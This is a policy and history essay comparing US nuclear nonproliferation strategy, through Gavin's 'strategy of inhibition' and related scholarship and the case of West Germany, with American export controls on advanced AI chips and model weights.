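# The Strategy of Nuclear Inhibition and American Restrictions on AI Abroad

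## Background: nuclear weapons, advanced AI and American primacy

Nuclear inhibition is the historian Francis Gavin's name for American efforts since 1945 to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, among allies as well as enemies, or to limit the consequences where those efforts failed. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted other countries' access to the advanced chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), and has tried to restrict access to some AI models. In both fields it withholds something that other countries would find slow and expensive to make themselves, chiefly a kind of industrial plant in the nuclear case and a kind of chip in the case of AI.

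### What a bomb programme needs

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), a design that sets off the reaction, and a missile or aircraft to deliver it. The fissile material is the hardest part to obtain. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form used in weapons. Enrichment plants raise that share, now mostly with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms separate slightly from the heavier ones at each stage. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

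A government that wants to stop another state from building a bomb can do little to control the design, which is information, and most states already own aircraft that could deliver one. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states, limits trade in missiles. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are a better target. Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe in *AI and the A-bomb* that few states have been able to enrich or reprocess at an industrial scale, and that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border. A state without one of these plants cannot make a bomb unless it buys or steals the enriched uranium or plutonium.

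But the plants also have civilian uses. Klyman and Piliero treat bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing as steps with no peaceful purpose. This is too strong for reprocessing, since France separates plutonium from spent fuel and reuses it in its power reactors. A country that enriches uranium for its own reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making bomb-grade material, and the same centrifuges can do the rest. One kilogram of bomb-grade uranium takes roughly 200 kilograms of natural uranium, but once a plant has enriched the material to 4 per cent, only about 25 kilograms remain to process and some two thirds of the separation work is done.

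This is why Washington prefers that its partners buy fuel. Klyman and Piliero describe American energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, under which the partner receives fuel, uses it in light-water reactors, and agrees not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors (which can run on natural uranium and so need no enrichment plant). The United States would like all its partners to follow this pattern, but some have never accepted it. Japan, for example, has its own enrichment plant.

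### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

The main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China.

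The five promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any other state make them. All the other members promise not to receive, make or seek help in making such weapons. They must also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that no material in their civilian nuclear industry is diverted to a weapons programme. No member may sell fissile material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply to the material.

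In exchange, the non-nuclear members get a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology, which Article IV calls an "inalienable right", and a promise in Article VI that every party will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Enforcement is lopsided, because inspectors verify that the non-nuclear members are not building weapons, while Article VI sets no date for the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm and gives no one the job of checking that they do.

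The treaty does not forbid a non-nuclear member to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel so long as inspectors can account for the material, although Washington has long refused to read Article IV as a right to enrich. Article X lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state could therefore build an enrichment or reprocessing plant lawfully and then leave the treaty. American pressure on particular governments, applied outside the treaty, has mostly been meant to close this gap.

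Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, published in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The United States and Russia hold almost 86 per cent of them.

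### What a frontier AI model needs

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Developers train these models by running enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. Training also takes skilled engineers, electricity, many specialised chips and the money to pay for them. "Compute" is the processing capacity these chips supply, both for training a model and for running it afterwards (inference).

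The computing power used in a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, doubling about every six months, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations). The largest data centre in operation when he wrote, in late 2025, held the equivalent of about 275,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each H200 can draw up to 700 watts, so that many would draw close to 200 megawatts at full power, before cooling. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis from the last months of the Biden administration, American firms were already looking abroad for capital, land and energy, which is why countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates matter here.

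Of all these inputs, chips are the one that the United States and its allies can most plausibly withhold. McGuire, who advocates the controls, argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that the American lead rests on computing power alone. Many engineers would dispute his ranking of the two countries' talent or algorithms, but chips would still offer the most leverage, because no country can impose export controls on another's engineers or power stations.

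Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from South Korea. To restrict advanced chips, the United States therefore needs either its allies' cooperation or a law that applies to factories in their countries.

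### Compute, TPP and weights in one chip

The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working on. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, because multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from rating higher merely for doing less precise calculations. The South China Morning Post, which takes the figure of 15,832 from Bernstein Research, describes TPP as calculations per second and leaves out the bit length.

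Regulators can add up TPP across chips. A Commerce Department rule released in November 2026 applies to data centres that give companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 758 H200s, a tiny fraction of what the largest data centres hold.

TPP does not measure memory, however. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that the H200 and the older H100 contain the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and their TPP is identical. But the H200 has six stacks of a newer type of memory, while the H100 has five. NVIDIA lists the H200's memory as 141 gigabytes, readable at 4.8 terabytes a second, and claims that the chip runs Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, 1.9 times as fast as the H100. The claim comes from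 the seller, but it concerns inference, the work in which memory speed matters most. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which rewrote American licensing policy for this class of chip, set a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as on TPP.

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and whoever has them can run the model without repeating the training. The same Llama model, Llama 2 70B, has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which just fits in the memory of a single H200 and leaves almost no room for generating answers. They would also fit on a portable drive. Frontier models are larger and spread over many chips, but their weights can still be stored and copied as files.

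Training a more capable model takes thousands of chips, but using an existing one takes only a copy and far fewer chips to run it. Klyman and Piliero stress that very little can stop a model's spread once its developer has released it openly, and that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove its safety limits with a little more training. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security nonetheless placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Bureau never enforced that rule, and its November 2026 rule rescinds it.

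### How an export licence reaches goods made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. An export licence is its permission to sell a controlled item abroad or to pass it on there. BIS's authority over goods shipped from an American port is straightforward. An H200 made in Taiwan may never enter the United States, so BIS controls it through the foreign direct product rule.

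Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made outside the United States falls under American export law if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. The Bureau's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so in principle one American-designed testing machine can be enough. Because chip designers use American software and chip factories use American machines, the rules cover nearly all advanced chips.

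Whether an item subject to American law needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who is buying it and what the buyer will do with it. If a dealer ships H200s from Taiwan to Spain, a sale to a Spanish university would normally need no licence. A sale to the Spanish subsidiary of a Chinese company would need one, because advanced chips require a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country on the American arms-embargo list, which includes China.

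When the law requires a licence, the outcome depends largely on the standard of review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of approval for most destinations, under which officials approve an application unless they find a reason not to, and a presumption of denial for embargoed countries and companies based there. Case-by-case review falls between the two, and BIS moved direct sales of the H200 to China to that standard in January 2026. Changing the standard can open or close a market even when the technical thresholds stay the same.

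A buyer who resells the chip abroad may need permission again. Under the November 2026 rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can also need it if their owner starts renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. These controls may not work well in practice. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip dies for the Chinese company Huawei in 2023 and 2024, while the rules that should have prevented it were in force.

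### Primacy and security guarantees

Primacy is a state's position as clearly the strongest power, and a strategy of primacy aims to keep that position. A security guarantee is a promise to defend another state if someone attacks it, as NATO members promise one another in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. These guarantees can discourage allies from building nuclear weapons, because an ally that trusts the guarantee has less reason to build them and one that depends on it could lose that protection by trying.

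American officials do talk about AI in terms of primacy. BIS justified its January 2026 policy by the need to maintain "technological superiority", and under the 2018 statute behind the chip controls, national security requires American leadership in science and technology. The 2023 rule also rests on other kinds of reasons, including that advanced AI could help China improve weapons of mass destruction and other advanced arms. A state might restrict a technology because it is dangerous in certain hands, or because the state wants to stay ahead of everyone. These motives are easier to tell apart when the restrictions fall on a friend than when they fall on a rival.

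Americans who oppose the controls use this vocabulary too, so it proves little on its own. The Carnegie analysis contrasts people who want to confine advanced AI to a small circle of allies with people who want to spread American systems abroad as fast as possible. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, from the second camp, calling for the free proliferation of open American models to secure Western dominance.

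Gavin argues that the United States inhibited the spread of nuclear weapons to allies as well as enemies, in large part to protect its own position and freedom to act. Do its restrictions on AI chips and models follow the same logic? And do the affected states resist as the nuclear latecomers did, by building at home what they cannot buy, finding another supplier, or demanding something in return for going without?

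## Gavin's account of the strategy of inhibition

Most histories of American strategy after 1945 focus on two aims, containing the Soviet Union and opening other countries' economies and politics. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) adds a third, inhibition. Gavin argues that it was independent of the other two and sometimes worked against them, and that Washington often pursued it regardless of another country's politics, economic system or alliance status.

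### The puzzle

The effort looked unlikely to succeed. In *To Stem the Tide* (2015), written for the debate over that year's nuclear deal with Iran, Gavin points out that nuclear weapons give a state more security than any other weapon, and that dozens of states now know how to build them. Attempts to stop the spread of earlier weapons, from gunpowder to battleships, had failed. President Eisenhower compared nonproliferation to "sitting on the beach and waiting for the rising tide to stop". The United States was also an odd country to attempt this, because two oceans protected it, no army threatened its borders, and it had avoided peacetime alliances and large standing forces for a century and a half.

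After 1945 the United States signed alliances around the world, stationed troops abroad to back them, and negotiated treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Gavin accepts that the Soviet threat drove much of this. But containment does not explain why Washington worked with Moscow against the nuclear ambitions of its own allies, or why it urged Britain to give up its nuclear weapons or place them under American control. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, note that the United States moved to cut Britain off from promised nuclear cooperation immediately after the Second World War, although the two had built the bomb together. American alliances also expanded and deepened after the Soviet Union collapsed. Gavin also cites an American request that Moscow join in strikes on China's nuclear programme, but this is weaker evidence because China was an enemy too,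 and containment gave Washington its own reasons to want the programme gone.

In a memorandum of February 1956, Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, gave priority to efforts to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' nuclear weapons programmes. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, quotes it in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of Gavin's article and three others on related subjects. Stassen's wording is close to Gavin's own description of the aim, "slow, halt, and reverse". One memorandum cannot show that Eisenhower's government acted on the priority, and in the same years it was sharing nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme.

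### Why a strong state would mind

Gavin gives two reasons for inhibition, protection from nuclear attack and freedom of action, and in the Iran essay he ranks freedom of action higher. Policymakers worried that someone might use a nuclear weapon against the United States, deliberately or by accident, but he argues that a deliberate attack would be close to suicide for the state or terrorist that tried it. Policymakers worried more that other countries' nuclear weapons could deter the United States.

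Gavin sets aside the fear of nuclear accidents too quickly, because the threat of retaliation does not prevent them. But his point about freedom of action still holds. Suppose a president wants to threaten a small hostile state with invasion. If the state has only conventional forces, he must weigh the losses from a war he would expect to win. If it has a few nuclear weapons that could reach an American base or an allied city, he must weigh the loss of that base or city, and he may decide not to make the threat. The small state can deter him even if it has no prospect of winning the war. Gavin calls nuclear weapons "the great equalizer" for this reason, and quotes a senior official in the George W. Bush administration: "My ideal number of nuclear-weapons states is one."

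Gavin writes that the United States restrains other states to serve its own interests, though greater global security may be a welcome by-product. Anderson and colleagues separate national and global interests less strictly. They argue that the most powerful states are the most willing to provide public goods, because their interests come closest to those of the system as a whole, and that such states also have the most freedom to lose.

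Some other articles in Maddux's forum offer further reasons. In one, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller stress the fear that one country's open nuclear test would discredit American policy and lead others to follow. In another, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that both superpowers had found their newly nuclear allies harder to manage. Any of these reasons could lead Washington to oppose a friendly country's bomb, so opposition alone does not show that its motive was freedom of action.

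### The tools

Gavin sorts the tools of inhibition into legal, coercive and assurance strategies, which American officials used separately or together. The legal tools include the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), test bans and the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. The coercive tools include export controls, sanctions, sabotage, preventive attack and threats to abandon an ally. Washington reassures states with security guarantees, American troops on their soil and sales of conventional arms.

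These tools are more useful in combination. Washington can reassure an ally with a security guarantee and also threaten to withdraw it. A hostile state has no guarantee to lose, so Washington has to rely on sanctions and the threat of force, or offer a deal, as it did with Iran in 2015. Even with allies, it is hard to know which part of the arrangement restrained them. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the forum, asks how much front-line states cared about the promise itself and how much about the American soldiers who made it believable.

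American efforts also continued after a state had built a weapon. Rabinowitz and Miller studied Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, all friendly governments that Washington failed to stop. Washington asked each of them not to test its weapons or declare them openly. Gavin counts this as inhibition, since a hidden arsenal does less to encourage other states to build their own. Secrecy also spared Washington a public quarrel with a useful partner, and Leopoldo Nuti, a historian of Italian and American nuclear policy, thinks this mattered more.

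The tools can interfere with one another. According to Anderson and colleagues, an alliance that reassures an ally may frighten the ally's enemy into seeking a bomb. Civilian nuclear cooperation gives Washington leverage over a partner's programme but also teaches the partner skills that a weapons programme needs. And American officials have urged nuclear restraint while keeping a large arsenal designed in part to destroy other countries' weapons.

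American leverage also depends on whether the other state has other suppliers. When the United States negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with Vietnam in 2014, it wanted a binding promise not to enrich uranium. Japan and Russia were willing to sell Vietnam reactors with fewer conditions, and Washington settled for a non-binding statement of intent. Anderson and colleagues attribute this concession to the decline of the American nuclear industry. The United States supplied only 4 of the 33 foreign-built power reactors whose construction began after 2000, while Russia and China supplied 19.

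### What the nuclear-revolution school expects

Gavin was arguing against an influential school of thought about nuclear weapons that goes back to the strategist Bernard Brodie. According to Rovner's *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*, Brodie argued in 1946 that these weapons were too powerful to use, so the main purpose of armed forces could no longer be to win wars. The political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz later developed this idea into a theory of how nuclear-armed states behave.

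The theory starts from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. No gain would be worth losing several cities, so even a small force is enough to deter an attacker if it can survive the first strike. Extra weapons add little beyond that point, because an enemy with ten times as many still cannot escape retaliation. Conquering a nuclear-armed state becomes almost impossible, so such a state can feel secure without worrying much about allies, territory or the size of its rivals' arsenals.

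If this is right, the spread of nuclear weapons should not alarm a strong country. New nuclear states would face the same risks as the old ones and become cautious too. They could do little with the weapons except deter attack because, as Jervis put it, nuclear weapons "can kill but not influence". Waltz went furthest, suggesting that "more may be better". He also argued that if a country feels insecure and believes a bomb will help, American opposition "will not prevail". He held that nuclear weapons make alliances obsolete, which would leave Washington without its main inducement for other countries to forgo the bomb.

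Many who accept the theory's central point worry more about proliferation than Waltz did. Avey (2023) attributes to only some of the theory's proponents the view that managed proliferation is not particularly dangerous. American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are therefore better evidence against Waltz than against Jervis.

Gavin accepts much of the theory. He too thinks that a few nuclear weapons are enough to deter a much stronger enemy, which is why he doubts that a small state would attack the United States. But Waltz mainly asked whether more nuclear states would make war less likely, while Gavin asks how they would affect the position of the strongest state. If nuclear weapons make weak countries safe from attack, the United States loses the most, because it is the country best able to attack them. It therefore has a strong reason to oppose the spread of the bomb even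 if deterrence is as easy as Waltz believed.

Waltz's separate claim that opposing proliferation is futile has held up less well, since Washington has helped to talk or force several governments out of nuclear programmes. *Roundtable XI-21* (Rovner, Miller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a later book by Gavin that calls Waltz's case for proliferation "deeply problematic and contradictory".

### Superiority and the allies

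Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) compares the theory with the American record more broadly. If American leaders had followed its logic, they would have settled for a small arsenal meant only for deterrence, avoided heavy spending on missile defence, and managed the spread of nuclear weapons instead of fighting it. They did none of this. Gavin notes that the United States has faced almost no threat of conquest since 1865, and so had less need of nuclear weapons for its own survival than almost any other country. Yet no state has spent more on them, and in 2019 the United States planned to spend another $1.3 trillion over the following few decades.

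The United States also kept seeking nuclear superiority. For about fifteen years after losing its nuclear monopoly, it worked to build far more deliverable weapons than anyone else. In the late 1960s and the 1970s it reluctantly accepted equal numbers with the Soviet Union, but it went on seeking an advantage in quality. It built more accurate missiles, such as the Trident D-5, and spent heavily on finding Soviet submarines and mobile launchers. Such capabilities are most useful for counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. A 2003 RAND report that Gavin quotes found the planned American force larger than deterrence by retaliation required, and best suited to a pre-emptive attack on Russian or Chinese nuclear forces.

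Counterforce is connected to the spread of nuclear weapons through the American security guarantee. If Moscow could destroy American cities, an ally might doubt that Washington would risk them by fighting on its behalf. A counterforce arsenal, able to destroy many Soviet weapons before their launch, would partly ease that doubt. The United States would suffer less in a war, so its promise would be easier to believe and the ally would have less reason to build its own bomb. Heather Williams, in her review of Gavin's book for Rovner and colleagues, puts extended deterrence (nuclear protection of allies) at the centre of his account and treats preventing further spread as its main purpose. She points out the awkward result that American disarmament would make it harder to keep allies non-nuclear.

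Gavin's argument explains why a country with so little to fear from invasion would want so large an arsenal. But American nuclear superiority did not always reassure allies. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, when the American advantage was enormous. The same weapons would have been useful for containing the Soviet Union even if the United States had not been concerned about allied bombs, so their existence cannot show which purpose mattered more.

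The record also does not refute the theory as directly as Gavin suggests. Waltz knew about the American build-up and thought it was a mistake, calling American estimates of what deterrence required "absurdly high". A theory of what nuclear weapons make it sensible to do can be right even when a government acts foolishly, although it is then a poor predictor of what governments do.

Gavin's conclusion in 2019 is broader than the one he reached in 2015. He now argues that the United States' overriding goal for nuclear weapons has been to resist whatever in the nuclear revolution exposes it to attack or limits its freedom to act. It has pursued this goal sometimes by seeking superiority and planning to use nuclear weapons first, and sometimes by discouraging everyone from wanting them. The broader argument explains policies that look contradictory, but it is harder to test because both a build-up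 and a campaign for restraint count as support.

### Kroenig on power projection

If the United States opposes the spread of nuclear weapons to protect its own freedom of action, other strong states should do the same. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig turned this idea into a general theory in a 2014 article, which the political theorist S.M. Amadae discusses in Craig, Amadae and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-35* (2024). Kroenig holds that a country opposes the spread of nuclear weapons to places where it can project military power. If it can invade or bomb another country, it loses that option, or finds it much more dangerous, once the other country has nuclear weapons. A country that can't project power there has less to lose, and may even welcome a bomb that constrains a stronger rival.

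He contrasts this with the idea that states oppose proliferation by their enemies but tolerate or support it among their friends. On Kroenig's theory, a state's ability to project power matters more than its friendships. China, France, Britain and Russia can project power only in limited regions, so their interest in nonproliferation is limited too. The United States can send forces almost anywhere, so it opposes the spread of nuclear weapons almost everywhere. This would explain why it has pressed its friends so often, and why China openly favoured widespread proliferation as a way to restrict American power in the 1960s, when it could not project much force abroad.

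Amadae thinks China's later behaviour counts against Kroenig's theory. Because North Korea is on China's border, the theory implies that China should have worked hard to keep it from getting a bomb. She describes China's position as neutral and sympathetic to North Korean security concerns. "Neutral" understates Chinese opposition, since China voted for repeated rounds of UN sanctions on the programme from 2006 to 2017. But China has generally stopped short of pressure that might bring down the North Korean government, and the ability to project power does not explain that restraint. China may value North Korea as a buffer against American forces in the South.

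Kroenig's theory also implies that the American commitment should weaken if American military reach does. Anderson and colleagues make the related argument that American power has supplied both the means and much of the motive to prevent proliferation, and that China, Iran and North Korea have become better able to resist American forces in their own regions.

### Gibbons on why other states agreed

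Gavin and Kroenig explain why the United States wanted other countries to abstain from nuclear weapons. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that so many of them agreed because of American leadership. She uses "hegemon" to mean a state whose unmatched material power allows it to create order among other states, and she argues that the United States used this position to bring countries into the NPT and keep them there.

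She classifies states by how firmly they are embedded in the American-led order, from high through moderate and weak to antagonistic. The more a state gains from this order, the less persuasion it should need to join the treaty. She then looks at which tools Washington used: low-cost diplomacy, high-cost diplomacy, positive inducements or coercion. Her cases are Indonesia, Japan, Egypt, South Africa and Cuba, which range from a close American ally to a state under American embargo. For each, she asks whether American effort better explains when and how the state accepted the treaty than its security needs, its domestic politics or its view of the treaty's fairness.

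The strongest evidence that Gibbons's reviewers discuss comes from the 1990s. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and when its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it, many non-nuclear states wanted something in return, above all a ban on nuclear tests. According to Gibbons's account, which Amadae's review follows, Washington split the Non-Aligned Movement, the large group of states that had joined neither Cold War bloc, by persuading South Africa not to support Indonesia's demand. The members extended the treaty indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states received no legally binding commitments in exchange. This is hard to explain if the non-nuclear states had joined mainly because they thought the bargain was fair.

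Her cases are better suited to explaining why countries join a treaty than why they forgo a bomb. Of the five countries, only South Africa had built nuclear weapons, and it had dismantled them before it joined. Cuba's membership is little evidence of what would have stopped a government that badly wanted a weapon.

Nicholas Miller, who reviewed the book favourably, thinks Gibbons plays down coercion. He cites research by Michal Onderco, another reviewer, that found more American pressure at the 1995 conference than her account suggests. This matters for the comparison with Gavin, who puts threats alongside rewards. If states joined mostly because they valued the American-led order, Washington could expect them to stay as long as the order benefited them. If Washington had to pressure them, their consent would be less secure as American power declined.

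Gibbons and her reviewers also disagree about disarmament. She argues that the United States did not need to make progress on disarmament to get what it wanted in the past, but that charges of hypocrisy will eventually weaken the treaty, especially if American power declines. She therefore wants the nuclear powers to take Article VI, their promise to negotiate towards disarmament, more seriously. Miller doubts that disarmament will start to matter now after mattering so little for decades. Tom Sauer, a Belgian specialist on disarmament, calls her position contradictory. Her position can be consistent, since a hegemon can ignore complaints that a weaker state would have to answer, but her historical cases cannot show how much disarmament would be enough if American power declined.

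Amadae objects that the United States guarantees its allies protection but also expects states to which it promises nothing to forgo nuclear weapons. She connects this to an American strategy that seeks advantage over all rivals. Gibbons replies that a strong nonproliferation regime is compatible with many nuclear strategies, and that people who favour a purely defensive arsenal often support such a regime too.

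### How consistent, and how successful?

The reviewers in Maddux's forum mostly accept that nonproliferation mattered more to Washington than earlier historians had realised, but they are less sure that it mattered as consistently as Gavin claims. Nuti thinks that Gavin emphasises continuity and gives too little attention to the exceptions, which are harder to explain. In the late 1950s, for example, the Eisenhower administration shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies, and in some places American control over them became dangerously weak. Nuti points out that this sharing stimulated European interest in nuclear weapons, even if it can be described as an attempt to discourage independent European arsenals. He attributes the later change of policy partly to the growth of Soviet nuclear strength. Bélanger's (2018) doctoral thesis on American nonproliferation policy likewise finds some leniency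 towards allies from the 1950s to the 1970s and a more uniform effort afterwards.

Roehrlich suspects that people exaggerate this consistency when it is politically useful. While pursuing the NPT, the Johnson administration claimed in a background paper that every administration since the war had tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and left out Atoms for Peace. She sees a similar tendency in the scholarship that appeared around the Iran deal. Gavin did use his history to defend that deal, arguing that Barack Obama's policy was in line with that of every president since Truman. This is a reason to give more weight to what officials wrote in private than to what they said when promoting a treaty, though it does not make the history wrong.

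The political scientist Julia Macdonald points out that if inhibition includes civilian nuclear cooperation, American nuclear weapons on allied territory and plans for shared nuclear forces, it is hard to say what would fall outside the definition. She thinks Gavin and the others use documents well enough to avoid this problem for now, but that each policy added to the list makes this harder.

It is no easier to establish whether the strategy succeeded. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, compares today's nine nuclear states with predictions in the 1960s that there could soon be 20 to 25. The number is the same as it was thirty years ago, since South Africa left the group and North Korea joined it. The magazine gives several explanations, including a widely shared norm, cooperation between the major powers and American guarantees, but with so few cases it is difficult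 to separate their effects. The old forecasts are also a poor baseline, because they may have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb. Sauer adds that the number of nuclear states has risen from five to nine since the treaty opened for signature, which he does not regard as a success.

Studies of individual countries are more persuasive, because historians can follow what American officials threatened and what the other government then did. Even in these studies, the outcome may not be simply nuclear or non-nuclear. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, describes a range of positions short of a full arsenal, including keeping the ability to build a weapon quickly. A government may stop its weapons programme under American pressure but keep much of the knowledge. Gavin also considers inhibition a heavy burden, involving expensive commitments,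 sacrificed interests and even war.

### Telling inhibition from containment

To show that inhibition was a separate aim, one needs cases in which it would have led Washington to act differently from containment. An enemy's nuclear programme is not such a case, because both aims give the United States a reason to oppose it. The more useful cases are these:

| Situation | If containment comes first, Washington should | If inhibition comes first, Washington should |
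|---|---|---|
| An ally seeks a bomb that would strengthen it against the rival | tolerate or help the programme | press the ally to stop, even at some cost to the alliance |
| The rival also wants to stop that ally | side with the ally | work with the rival |
| An ally has already built a bomb | accept it and make use of it | try to limit, hide or reverse it |
| Rivalry becomes more intense | give useful partners more latitude | keep up the pressure |
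| The rivalry ends | lose interest in other countries' programmes | continue the effort |

The evidence for Gavin's account is mixed. Cooperation with Moscow, pressure on allies and the continued effort after 1991 support it. Expanding alliances after the Cold War is weaker support, because the United States also enlarged them to consolidate democracy and markets in eastern Europe. But Washington set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it sold Israel F-4 fighters without requiring it to sign the NPT. Macdonald suspects that Washington would have been tougher on both countries if they had been less useful. Nuti goes further and concludes that the United States put the Cold War ahead of inhibition when the two aims clashed.

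Gavin's claim can be true despite some of these defeats, since a government may have a separate aim and still sacrifice it to a more urgent one. The claim would be hard to defend if Washington gave up inhibition whenever containment required it. The most important evidence is therefore what the United States gave up, in troops, money or an ally's goodwill, to stop a bomb that would have helped it against the Soviet Union.

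Even when the United States made sacrifices to stop an ally from getting the bomb, its motive could have been containment if officials feared that this would split the alliance or provoke Moscow into war. Only the officials' private discussions can show whether they wanted to prevent those outcomes or to keep their own control and freedom of action. West Germany is a difficult case because a German bomb frightened the Soviet Union more than almost any other prospect, so preventing one served both aims.

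## West Germany: an ally kept non-nuclear with the rival's help

Washington worried more about West Germany's nuclear future than about any other ally's. The main Soviet army in Europe stood across the border in East Germany. West Germany had the industry to build a bomb, and although it had promised early on not to make one, the promise did not rule out getting one in other ways.

### The pledge of 1954 and its gaps

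In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pledged not to develop nuclear weapons within the Federal Republic. According to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024), West Germany had to make this pledge before it could join NATO and rearm. But the pledge applied only to work inside the country, so it did not stop the government from paying for weapons made elsewhere or accepting them from an ally.

Adenauer soon had a reason to consider both. In 1956 newspapers reported, with little basis, that the United States was about to cut its armed forces sharply, which alarmed the West German government. Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach American cities, and a smaller American garrison would make the guarantee harder to believe. In the late 1950s West Germany negotiated with France and Italy over joint production of nuclear weapons, until France ended the project in 1958. In the early 1960s German officials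 secretly discussed paying for French uranium enrichment, hoping that France would eventually provide Germany with weapons of its own. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy describes both episodes in an article for Good Authority, a political science website.

President Eisenhower did not object to a German bomb. He wanted "one main enemy at a time", according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, a collection of declassified documents covering 1954 to 1964. He would have struggled to persuade the other European allies to accept one, and most American officials disagreed with him. But his view fits poorly with Gavin's claim that Washington opposed the spread of the bomb to friends and enemies alike.

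American officials never found a German weapons programme. In July 1962 the embassy in Bonn reported no deliberate intention to start one, though some German leaders kept the possibility "at back of their minds". In a June 1963 estimate, intelligence analysts likewise found no plans for an independent force, but warned that large power reactors and a plant for separating plutonium would bring West Germany to the threshold of a weapons capability. By 1966, according to the National Security Archive, American analysts thought that the country could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years. Kennedy and Johnson were therefore trying to prevent something that a later German government might do, so it is hard to say how much their pressure achieved.

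### Kennedy's threat and the Multilateral Force

According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy asked Adenauer in November 1961 whether he still stood by the 1954 pledge. In September 1962 Kennedy told the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, that if Germany began a weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'". In February 1963 Kai-Uwe von Hassel, the West German defence minister, assured Kennedy that his country would not go on any nuclear "adventures", alone or with the French. Kennedy's staff did not rely on this assurance, and in May the White House ordered the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission to watch for any joint nuclear work by France and West Germany. The State Department's intelligence bureau found no evidence of a secret joint programme.

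Kennedy also offered West Germany a share in the Multilateral Force (MLF), a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several countries. The usual version had 25 surface ships carrying eight Polaris missiles each. West Germany would have helped to pay for the fleet and gained a limited say over its weapons, but Washington would have kept a veto on firing them. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that he wanted the MLF partly because it would weaken any German demand for a national nuclear force. He also hoped it would draw Britain and France away from their national forces. He warned the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that if the plan failed, the Germans were "bound to move in much more dangerous directions", perhaps through a partly clandestine arrangement with France.

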